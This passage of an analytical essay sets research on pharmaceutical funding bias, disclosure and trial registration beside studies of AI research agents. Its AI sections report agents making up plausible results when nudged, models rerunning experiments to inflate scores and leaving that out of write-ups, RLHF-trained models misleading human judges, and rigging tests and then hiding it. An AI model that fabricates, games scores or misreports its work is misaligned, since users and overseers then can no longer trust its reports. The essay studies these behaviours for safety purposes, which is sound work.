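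Such prompts can also lead agents to do things they weren't told to do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to reproduce published results. A nudging prompt told them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the original paper. Accuracy did not fall, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1% of tasks. But when the agents had correctly reported without this prompt that they couldn't complete the analysis, both now made up plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper.

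The prompt had asked for defensible analyses, not invented ones. The agents may have learned that finishing a task earns more reward than honestly reporting failure, but the experiment doesn't test this. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would think the nudge had helped.

### Overstating the result

The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for training language models, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

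Both models, Fable 5 and Sol, reported more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight runs will be about 1.4 points too high on average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own.

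The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the new mechanisms, and explained those mechanisms in detail even though they did little. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue. Much the same is true of spin in medical abstracts.

Lack of skill can explain the poor results but not the reruns, since the transcripts show that both models recognised the practice would inflate their scores. Epoch hadn't told them to exaggerate, so it is more plausible that they learned the behaviour from rewards in training, though not necessarily rewards for pleasing people. Developers also train models on checkable scores, and a model that has learned to raise a score by any available means would behave the same way. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, meaning the models got a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. They leave open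 whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The models may also have learned the style of their write-ups from the many human papers that oversell their novelty.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much better when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of their two projects. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The reason may be that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, which can report a failure, while Epoch set a score to beat. This is only a guess, because the setups differed in other ways too, but the change in behavior suggests that overstatement is not a fixed trait of the model.

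Other agents have corrected themselves without prompting. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents shared their studies and reviewed one another's. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

### What happens when only the report can change

A model that runs a whole study can go wrong at many points. Balani and Panda tested only the reporting step by giving a model finished statistics and asking it to interpret them. They used four sets of results and four prompts, and collected 30 reports for each combination. A second model compared every report with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the reports' conclusions were wrong.

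| Results given to the model | Neutral prompt | "Be completely honest" | Look hard for positive signs | Be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The neutral prompt began by saying that the user had run the study, and people usually hope that their own studies worked. A model with a strong tendency to please should therefore have made some of these reports too favourable. But only one of the 120 neutral reports reached a wrong conclusion, and only three had a slanted tone. The test was limited to one model and to short summaries in which the statistics pointed fairly clearly to the right answer, but it gave no sign of unprompted flattery.

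The critical prompt told the model to focus only on weaknesses, so obedience explains the 97% well. The figure may also be too high, because some of the model's criticisms could be fair even if the effect is real. One example is the criticism that the study had used the same AI model as a judge.

The 100% is more surprising. When the user asked for positive signs in a study with too little data, most reports rightly did not claim an effect. But they called the result a clean null, meaning good evidence that there is no effect, which the study was too small to provide. Someone hoping for a positive result would not have liked this answer, so the error looks more like a lack of skill than an attempt to please.

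The reports' tone changed much more easily than their facts. When the model had to look for positive signs in the large study with no effect, every conclusion was correct, but the judge marked the tone as slanted in 90% of reports. In a separate check, the judge found that only five of the experiment's 480 reports made a result look better than the data supported. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many of the slanted reports overemphasized the lack of an effect, or the judge was inconsistent. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that models readily produce the spin a sponsor would want.

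### Passing on somebody else's spin

A model can mislead its principal without favouring anyone if it repeats the slant in its sources. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested how language models interpret abstracts of cancer trials with and without spin. Spin influenced the models more easily than it influenced clinicians and medical researchers. The models could identify spin accurately when asked to look for it, but they still carried it into plain-language summaries for the public.

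The models could recognise spin but didn't do so unless asked. They may have followed the request too literally, since a faithful summary of a misleading abstract is also misleading. Training that rewards pleasing the user doesn't explain this well, because a patient who wants to understand a trial has no interest in making the drug look good. If a company sponsored the trial, the slant serves the company, although the model works for the patient. Medicine's funding effect can therefore reach the users of AI models even if the models have no bias towards their own principals.

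### Can approval teach a model to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the most direct test of how training for human approval affects models. Wen and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long passage and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person would try.

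Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training, so an instruction or a constant lack of skill can't easily explain the change. But their judges wanted correct answers, not favourable ones, so the study is evidence that approval can reward a model for hiding its mistakes, which is different from leaning towards a result the principal hopes for. The models were also far weaker than today's, and judges with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

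Newer work confirms that finished papers can hide how the work was done. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in papers by automated research systems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. A human or automated judge who rewards research based on the final paper could therefore reward flawed methods without noticing.

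The 2025 and 2026 experiments on research agents all used fully trained models, so none of them isolates the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing people. To isolate it, a researcher would need to have one model run the same study before and after preference training, both with and without a client who makes clear which result they hope for. The earlier version would follow instructions less well, which would complicate the comparison, but the main measure would be how much the client's hope changed each version's work.

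### Advertisers and makers

A drug company's interest is commercial, so the closest parallel in AI may be a recommendation that makes money for someone. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an early system that worked personalised advertisements into ChatGPT's answers. The researchers did this with a prompt, so the model was following instructions, not doing something it had learned from users' approval. The prompt lowered scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%.

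That small loss doesn't show whether the advice was still good, because the benchmarks test general ability. An assistant can answer every physics question correctly and still recommend the worse of two vacuum cleaners. The synthetic shopping test described earlier, in which an assistant asked only about features where a profitable product excelled, comes closer to measuring the harm to a buyer. In that test too, the researchers had built in the platform's interest.

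A model's favouritism towards its own maker is harder to separate from its training, because the maker controls all of that training. Finke and Casper found that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies more than those of other companies, which suggests that such a bias exists. But this finding concerns reputation, and it doesn't show that the same systems would recommend their maker's product over a better one. A fair test would describe two products, one clearly better for the buyer, and change only which company sells each. Running it on models from several companies would help to separate favouritism from fame, since a product that every model recommends may simply be well known.

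If such a test found favouritism, users' approval would be an unlikely cause, because users have no reason to prefer answers that favour the maker. More likely causes would be hidden instructions, the maker's choice of training data, or judges who follow the maker's guidelines. The maker would then resemble the drug company more than the user does, as is also true when flattery comes from a developer's choice of training data.

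## Does disclosing a conflict of interest correct for it?

Medical journals and regulators most often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure, partly because it lets companies keep funding research as before. Disclosure could help by leading readers to discount the work by the right amount, by making the people who have to disclose behave better, or by helping researchers measure the bias.

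### Do readers adjust?

A reader who learns that a drug's maker paid for a trial still has to work out how much difference the money made. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors adjust for funding at all. The researchers gave 269 specialists in internal medicine abstracts of invented trials of invented drugs. Each doctor read three abstracts, which differed in rigour (low, medium or high) and in funding. An abstract listed a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

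The doctors could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But at the same level of rigour, company funding, compared with NIH funding, roughly halved the odds of a doctor being more willing to prescribe the drug (odds ratio 0.52). The reduction was about the same for the most rigorous trials as for the least rigorous.

Readers have reason to discount company-funded trials somewhat, because an abstract can't show whether the company withheld other trials or hired a ghostwriter, but it's hard to know by how much. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, argue that readers should judge a trial by its rigour and not by its funder. In three leading journals, they found that company-funded trials were more often double-blind and more often included a placebo. But 82% of the company-funded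 trials had a positive main result, compared with 54% of the others, and the comparison left out unpublished trials. This kind of rigour doesn't remove the tilt towards favourable results, as Cochrane's review had already found. A reader who knows only who funded a trial can do little better than apply the same average discount to every sponsored trial, including those that need none.

Other experiments found smaller reactions or none. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that a funding disclosure made no clear difference to how credible they rated a trial of a fictitious drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a study of 354 general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

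The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomised the journal's reviewers to see or not see authors' disclosures. The study covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Most manuscripts had reviewers in both groups, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper.

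Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had something to disclose, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85, so disclosure didn't lower them. The journal's editors had said it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision, and the study was easily large enough to detect a difference of that size.

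Most of the disclosures did not involve companies, and a reviewer has little reason to score a paper lower because a government funded it. But even the 115 manuscripts that reported commercial funding scored 2.88 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it. The confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.30, so a fall of 0.4 is unlikely.

In a survey afterwards, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosures remembered seeing them. Reviewers also said that conflicts of interest matter and that they could correct for those conflicts. Yet when asked what score they would have given had they been in the other group, they named almost exactly the same score.

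John and colleagues suggest why doctors in experiments react more strongly to disclosures than reviewers do. Doctors who read several short abstracts in a row will notice that the funder keeps changing, and they know they are supposed to distrust industry. A reviewer with a full manuscript has much else to think about, and nobody has told reviewers whether a disclosure should lead them to recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for a statistician.

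### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, reports the best-known experiment on people who disclose conflicts of interest. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for the guessers.

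Some advisers earned more when the guess of a jar's value was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was too high. In half of the sessions with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the advice told the guesser how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from an accurate guess | Adviser gains from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
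|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. The guessers trusted the advice less, and the gap between advice and guess widened by about $2.50, but that wasn't enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

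The harm to the guessers is less certain than the change in the advice. People tend to underestimate the value of a jar of coins, so the higher advice given with disclosure made the average guess almost exactly right. The guessers earned less because their guesses were more scattered, but the drop was only borderline statistically significant.

Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and real houses in Pittsburgh, whose prices people could judge more accurately. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose it $255,000. Researchers have since also found that disclosure increases the exaggeration, but its effect on the people receiving the advice is less clear.

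*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. They may inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it, or they may feel that a warning makes biased advice fair. The evidence for the second reason is stronger. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. In a study of the first reason, some advisers inflated their advice, but a smaller group toned it down to avoid looking suspicious.

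Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice to roll for prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers gained only if the chooser picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of choosers took it if the adviser's interest was not disclosed and 81% if it was, although those who were told said they trusted the advice less. Choosers felt that refusing would look like an accusation or an unwillingness to help. The pressure eased when they learned of the conflict from somebody else, decided in private or had time to think.

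### When disclosure improves behaviour

Disclosure can also make advisers more careful. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect depends on what advisers think people in their position normally do. When members of the public had to disclose a conflict, those playing financial advisers tended to give more biased advice, but those playing medical advisers gave less biased advice. Real financial and medical professionals typically became less biased too. Sah argues that this happens because disclosure reminds people of the norm, whether that is to put the client first or to look after oneself.

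The effect of disclosure also depends on whether the adviser can avoid the conflict. The experiments in *Nothing to Declare* suggest that people who know they will have to disclose a conflict may avoid it if they can. In the coin experiment, advisers couldn't avoid it because the researchers assigned their incentives.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the encouraging results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Patients have more trouble correcting for a bias that the doctor hasn't noticed, and the doctor may see nothing to restrain.

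None of these experiments involved writing up a trial, so they can't show that a conflict-of-interest statement makes a paper more biased. The point about avoidable conflicts probably applies to trial papers too, since an academic can decline a consulting fee that would look bad in print, but a drug company can't stop having an interest in its own drug.

### The American payments register

Open Payments is a public US database of what drug and device companies pay doctors, from research grants to lunches. Congress required it in the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010. Companies started recording payments in August 2013, and the first data came out in September 2014. The database was meant to inform patients and to deter doctors from taking money that patients might find suspect.

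Public disclosure has hardly informed patients. In *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,180 adults just before the first release of payment data and again two years later. They compared people in most of the country with residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. After two years, only about 3% of people knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, which was no improvement. An earlier study had found that 65% of patients saw a doctor who had taken them.

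In the survey, awareness that the information was public did rise by 9.6 percentage points relative to the comparison states. Most of this difference came from a 6.7-point fall in the comparison states, while awareness elsewhere rose by only 3.2 points. The comparison group had 208 people, so the difference may be largely due to chance in who remembered the news coverage.

Doctors' behaviour seems to have changed more. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) looked at new prescriptions for brand-name statins, which often cost much more than generics. It compared 1,249 doctors on either side of the borders between states with and without earlier disclosure laws. The federal Act reduced new brand-name prescriptions by 7%, and by 15% among doctors whose patients' drugs had cost the most. Prescriptions of generic statins hardly changed.

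The fall was steepest after companies began recording payments but before anyone could look them up, so patients can't have caused it. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, a study of the Massachusetts law with 5,730 doctors in five states, found the same timing. It suggests that some doctors changed their habits to avoid appearing biased. Companies may also have cut back on payments they would have to report.

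These results are promising, but they come from a few states and particular kinds of drug. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* notes that studies of similar state laws reached differing conclusions. The heaviest prescribers, whose payments probably mattered most, continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees, according to Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*. Also, a doctor who prescribes fewer expensive statins has not necessarily become a less biased researcher.

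### What disclosures leave out

Almost everything we know about the funding effect depends on disclosure. Cochrane's reviewers could compare sponsored and independent trials only because papers named their funders, and Oostrom used acknowledgements and conflict-of-interest statements to identify sponsored arms. Researchers have also used Open Payments to link payments to prescribing. This would be a good reason to require disclosure even if no ordinary reader adjusted for it.

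Disclosures often give readers too little information to correct for a conflict of interest. In *Funder and authors' financial conflicts of interest information in trial publications*, Broager, Faltinsen and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 200 drug and device trials that entered the MEDLINE database in May 2022. They counted funder information as adequate if the paper named the funder and described its type of support and its role in the trial.

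| | Funder | Authors' financial interests |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with adequate information | 34% | 90% |
| Incomplete cases that the researchers could complete | 64 of 133 | 4 of 20 |
| Median time spent per trial | 13 minutes | 28 minutes |

Journals have largely succeeded in getting authors to describe their own interests, but not what the funder did. In 58% of the papers, the funder's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting was unclear. The funder's role may be the most useful thing to know, because the studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled weakly suggested that what a funder does affects the results more than whether it pays.

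A short search filled about half of the gaps, which would raise the share of trials with adequate funder information to roughly two-thirds. A reviewer combining 30 trials might reasonably take the time to search, but a doctor with a patient waiting won't.

### Warning users about flattery

An AI company could warn users under every answer that the model may tend to agree with them. The medical evidence suggests that this would do little by itself, though applying that evidence to AI is an inference.

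Cain and Moore came close to testing such a line in an experiment. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a vague warning that the person who supplied the suggestion might have wanted to sway them. Others learned which way the person was pushing, or that the number was random. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

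A warning about flattery also omits the numbers a user would need to correct for it. Suppose that half of all business plans are sound, and that a model praises 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the others. A plan it praises then has a 60% chance of being sound. If the model praised only 10% of the unsound plans, the chance would be 90%. These rates are invented. Users don't know the actual rates, which differ between models and topics. Even a user who knew them couldn't tell which praised plans were unsound.

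Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that people are also poor at noticing flattery of themselves. A user might accept that AI models flatter people in general and still think the answer they got was deserved, much as patients who accept that payments influence doctors tend to make an exception for their own doctor.

Comparing advice helps more than disclosure does. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from somebody without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if they received both at once, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A user could get a rough second opinion by asking the same question in a new conversation without saying what they hope to hear. That wouldn't reveal flattery of the model's maker, or a mistake the model makes in both conversations.

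A developer that warns users about flattery might also feel less obliged to fix it, just as advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat a warning as a remedy until someone has measured how users respond to it.

### Rewarding a model for admitting shortcuts

OpenAI tried a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After its GPT-5 Thinking model gave its main answer, OpenAI asked for a second one, called a confession, in which the model had to go through its instructions and state whether it had followed them. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the main answer.

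To see why the separation matters, suppose a model can't solve a programming task but can rig the test that checks the program.

| What the model does | One score for everything | Score for the answer alone | Score for the confession alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigs the test and hides it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rigs the test and admits it | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Says that it could not solve the task | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

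If a single score covers both the answer and any admission of cheating, a model that rigs a test scores highest by hiding it. Scoring the two separately lets the model admit the rigging without losing anything. But the rigged answer still scores higher than an honest failure, so this training gives the model no reason to stop rigging tests.

A conflict-of-interest statement differs from a confession in both content and incentive. The statement gives a reason why the work might be biased, but readers still have to guess whether it is, and how. A confession is supposed to identify what went wrong in this particular piece of work. In medicine, a trial's authors would have to write that they dropped the planned main outcome because it was disappointing. No sponsor rewards its authors for writing that, and it would make the paper less useful to the company.

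OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to tempt it into inventing facts, ignoring instructions, gaming a score or pursuing a hidden aim. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it hid 22% of its misbehaviour. The model often confessed even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

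The method depends on the judge that scores the confessions. If the judge can't find out what the model did, a false "nothing to report" may score as well as a true one. OpenAI argues that the truth is usually easiest to write, since a convincing lie takes more work. This is plausible for blatant cheating, where the model and often the judge can see the evidence. It is less reassuring for answers like those Wen and colleagues studied, whose faults people missed even when looking for them.

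A model also can't confess to a bias it doesn't recognise. Morganroth, the cardiologist who sincerely believed in suppressing extra heartbeats, would have had no bias to report. Similarly, a model that has picked up a habit of agreeing from its training data may "think" a business plan is good when it praises it. OpenAI found that missing confessions came more often from confusion than from an attempt to deceive.

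Confessions look better suited to shortcuts that a model knows about. For example, the two models in Epoch AI's experiment knew that their reruns would inflate their scores, but disclosed little or nothing about the reruns in their write-ups. Both models therefore had useful information to confess, though the write-ups were part of the work and don't show what either model would have admitted in a separate report.

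A confession only helps if someone acts on it. Confessions shown to the user have some of the same problems as other disclosures, although "I did not run the third test" is much easier to act on than "this model may make mistakes". A developer could instead use confessions to withhold bad answers or find faults in the model's training, so that nobody has to guess how much to discount an answer. But if the developer penalises the model for what it confesses, training will again reward it for not confessing.

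## Did trial registration and compulsory reporting reduce the bias?

Trial registration and compulsory reporting probably reduced the bias, but it is hard to say by how much, and many sponsors still ignore the rules. Disclosure tells readers that a company had a reason to tilt a trial, while these rules also make it harder for the company to hide what it planned and what it found.

### What the rules require

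To register a trial, researchers record its design and planned outcomes in a public database before patients enrol. The largest such database, the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance.

Unlike this rule, a 2007 US law requires sponsors to publish results. They must usually post a summary within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). A company seeking approval for a new product or use can take longer. The law exempts many studies, including the earliest drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

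| Rule | What it requires | Distortion it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule, 2005 | Register the trial and its outcomes before enrolling patients | Hidden trials and switched outcomes |
| US law, 2007 | Register most later-stage drug and device trials, and post their results | The same, plus hidden results |
| EU regulation, in application since 2022 | Post a summary of results, and a version for laypeople, generally within a year | Hidden results |

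Suppose a company registers ten trials of a drug and publishes four. A reviewer can see from the register that six are unpublished and can ask the company for the results. If the company has obeyed the reporting rules, those results are already on the register. The reviewer can also compare the main outcome in each paper with the one the company registered.

Registration and compulsory reporting don't correct a weak comparator. A company can register a trial of its schizophrenia drug against 12 mg of risperidone a day, run it as planned and post every result on time. An expert who read the entry could object to the dose before the first patient enrolled, but the company wouldn't have to change it. The same is true of a generous non-inferiority margin. Registration might even make such a trial look more trustworthy than it is.

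### Fewer successes in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

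Unpublished trials can't explain much of the drop in successful trials, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin think registration may have stopped researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make those their main outcomes, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate of the earlier trials, but it assumes researchers would have switched outcomes at every opportunity.

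Since registration coincides exactly with the later period, anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. They doubt that tougher comparators caused the fall, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

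Another possible explanation is that the later trials relied less on surrogate outcomes. The table sorts Kaplan and Irvin's list by type of main outcome, although a few trials could go in either row.

| Main outcome | Found a benefit, before 2000 | Found a benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Surrogates, such as blood pressure or narrowing of arteries | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

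The shift away from surrogate outcomes was large, but it explains little of the fall in the success rate, because success also became much rarer among trials that counted clinical events.

The choice of treatments may matter more. Ten of the 25 later results came from four research programmes, and five trials tested hormone therapy in women. If hormone therapy doesn't protect the heart, those five would have found no benefit under any rules. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Very large trials therefore usually show no significant benefit, but 8% is low even for them.

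The dates also make registration a less convincing cause. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers probably registered many of them when the work was well under way. Late registration could still prevent researchers from switching outcomes if they registered before seeing the results, but Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication.

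Registration may well have contributed to the drop from 57% to 8%, but the drop is not a reliable estimate of its effect. The study also provides little evidence about trials that companies design themselves. Oostrom's psychiatric data are more relevant to those trials. They show that the funding effect shrank by about two-thirds after 2005, though other rules were tightening at the same time.

### Do sponsors nudge results past the threshold?

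A sponsor could register an outcome, keep to it, and still adjust the analysis until the p-value fell from 0.06 to 0.04. If many sponsors did this, p-values just under 0.05 would be suspiciously common. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

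The researchers found no spike just past the threshold, although earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals in several fields. They excluded Colgate-Palmolive's trials, which could have created a false spike. The company had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, presumably meaning "0.05 or less".

The overall share of significant results looked more suspicious. Phase II trials are usually small and test whether a drug seems promising, while phase III trials are larger and count most in the FDA's approval decision.

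| Sponsor | Significant in phase II | Significant in phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| Companies | 45.7% | 70.6% |

An innocent explanation for the jump for companies is that they drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Suppose a company runs 100 phase II trials, of which 45 succeed. It takes the drugs from 18 of the 45 successes and 8 of the 55 failures into phase III. If every drug performs as it did before, 18 of the 26 phase III trials (69%) will succeed without any manipulation.

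To find out how much of the jump this selection explains, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the phase II result affected the chance of continuing to phase III, then calculated the phase III success rate that selection alone would produce.

| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
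| Part that dropping weak drugs explains | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained part | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part could easily be chance for the largest companies, but it is too large for that among smaller ones. Smaller companies' phase III results also jump in frequency at the 5% significance threshold and stay more frequent beyond it, which suggests that some of these companies withhold disappointing results rather than alter them. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, show no such jump. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose.

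The calculation assumes that a drug's phase III result is, on average, as strong as its phase II result. Phase III trials are larger, which makes real effects easier to detect, but drugs that got through phase II by luck should do worse in phase III. If these two tendencies don't roughly cancel out, the figure of 18.4 unexplained points is too high or too low.

Overall, the study is reassuring about the results that sponsors post on the register. But it doesn't compare them with results from before the register existed, so it can't show that registration made sponsors more honest. A trial against a weak comparator would also pass the study's check, because it can produce a low p-value without any manipulation.

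### Outcomes still change after registration

A trial register reveals a switched outcome only if somebody compares the register entry with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for trials in five leading journals that had endorsed CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials. They checked the papers as they came out and wrote a correction letter to the journal about each misreported trial.

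According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, 58 of the 67 trials checked were misreported. Their papers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing it, about five omissions and five additions per trial. These totals combine main and secondary outcomes, so they can't show whether switching of main outcomes had become rarer since the Danish trials of the 1990s. Omitting one of 20 secondary outcomes may also do little harm.

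Still, these journals had publicly committed to correct reporting, and their editors and reviewers could have looked up the planned outcomes before publication. The misreporting continued because either nobody checked properly or those who did check let it pass.

### Missing results and missing fines

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the US reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers.

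Gaps of this size can still mislead readers. If half of 100 trials are favourable and 25 of the unfavourable ones are missing, readers see 50 favourable results among 75 trials, or 67%. This is the worst case, since sponsors also fail to post favourable results. Lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) say that many sponsors don't know about the duty to report or forget the deadline.

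The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but it seems never to have done so under this law. By mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. In March 2026 the agency also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

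Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, and his colleagues defend this record. They estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov that began between 2017 and 2023, and say the agency's warnings have been very effective for the trials concerned. That may be true, but the agency has sent about ten formal notices in five years, so other sponsors have little to fear.

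The law seems to help even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of the universities' trials, while an earlier study had found results for 77% of trials subject to US reporting mandates. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

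Companies often comply with reporting rules better than universities do. In France, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that finished in 2021, but for only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

Compliance is worse under the newer European rule than in the United States. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had made no substantive results public for the other 98. His team also found 47 supposed results documents that omitted the number of participants, data for at least one main outcome, or both.

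National regulators in Europe can fine sponsors, but Bruckner had yet to see one do so. In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the European Medicines Agency mentions new email reminders and better tools for tracking late results, and promises to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026.

### Recording an AI agent's plan before it starts

An AI agent can repeat an experiment many times in an afternoon, so a reader of its report needs to know how many results it saw before choosing one. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new way of training a model beats the old one. The agent could file a plan like this before it runs anything:

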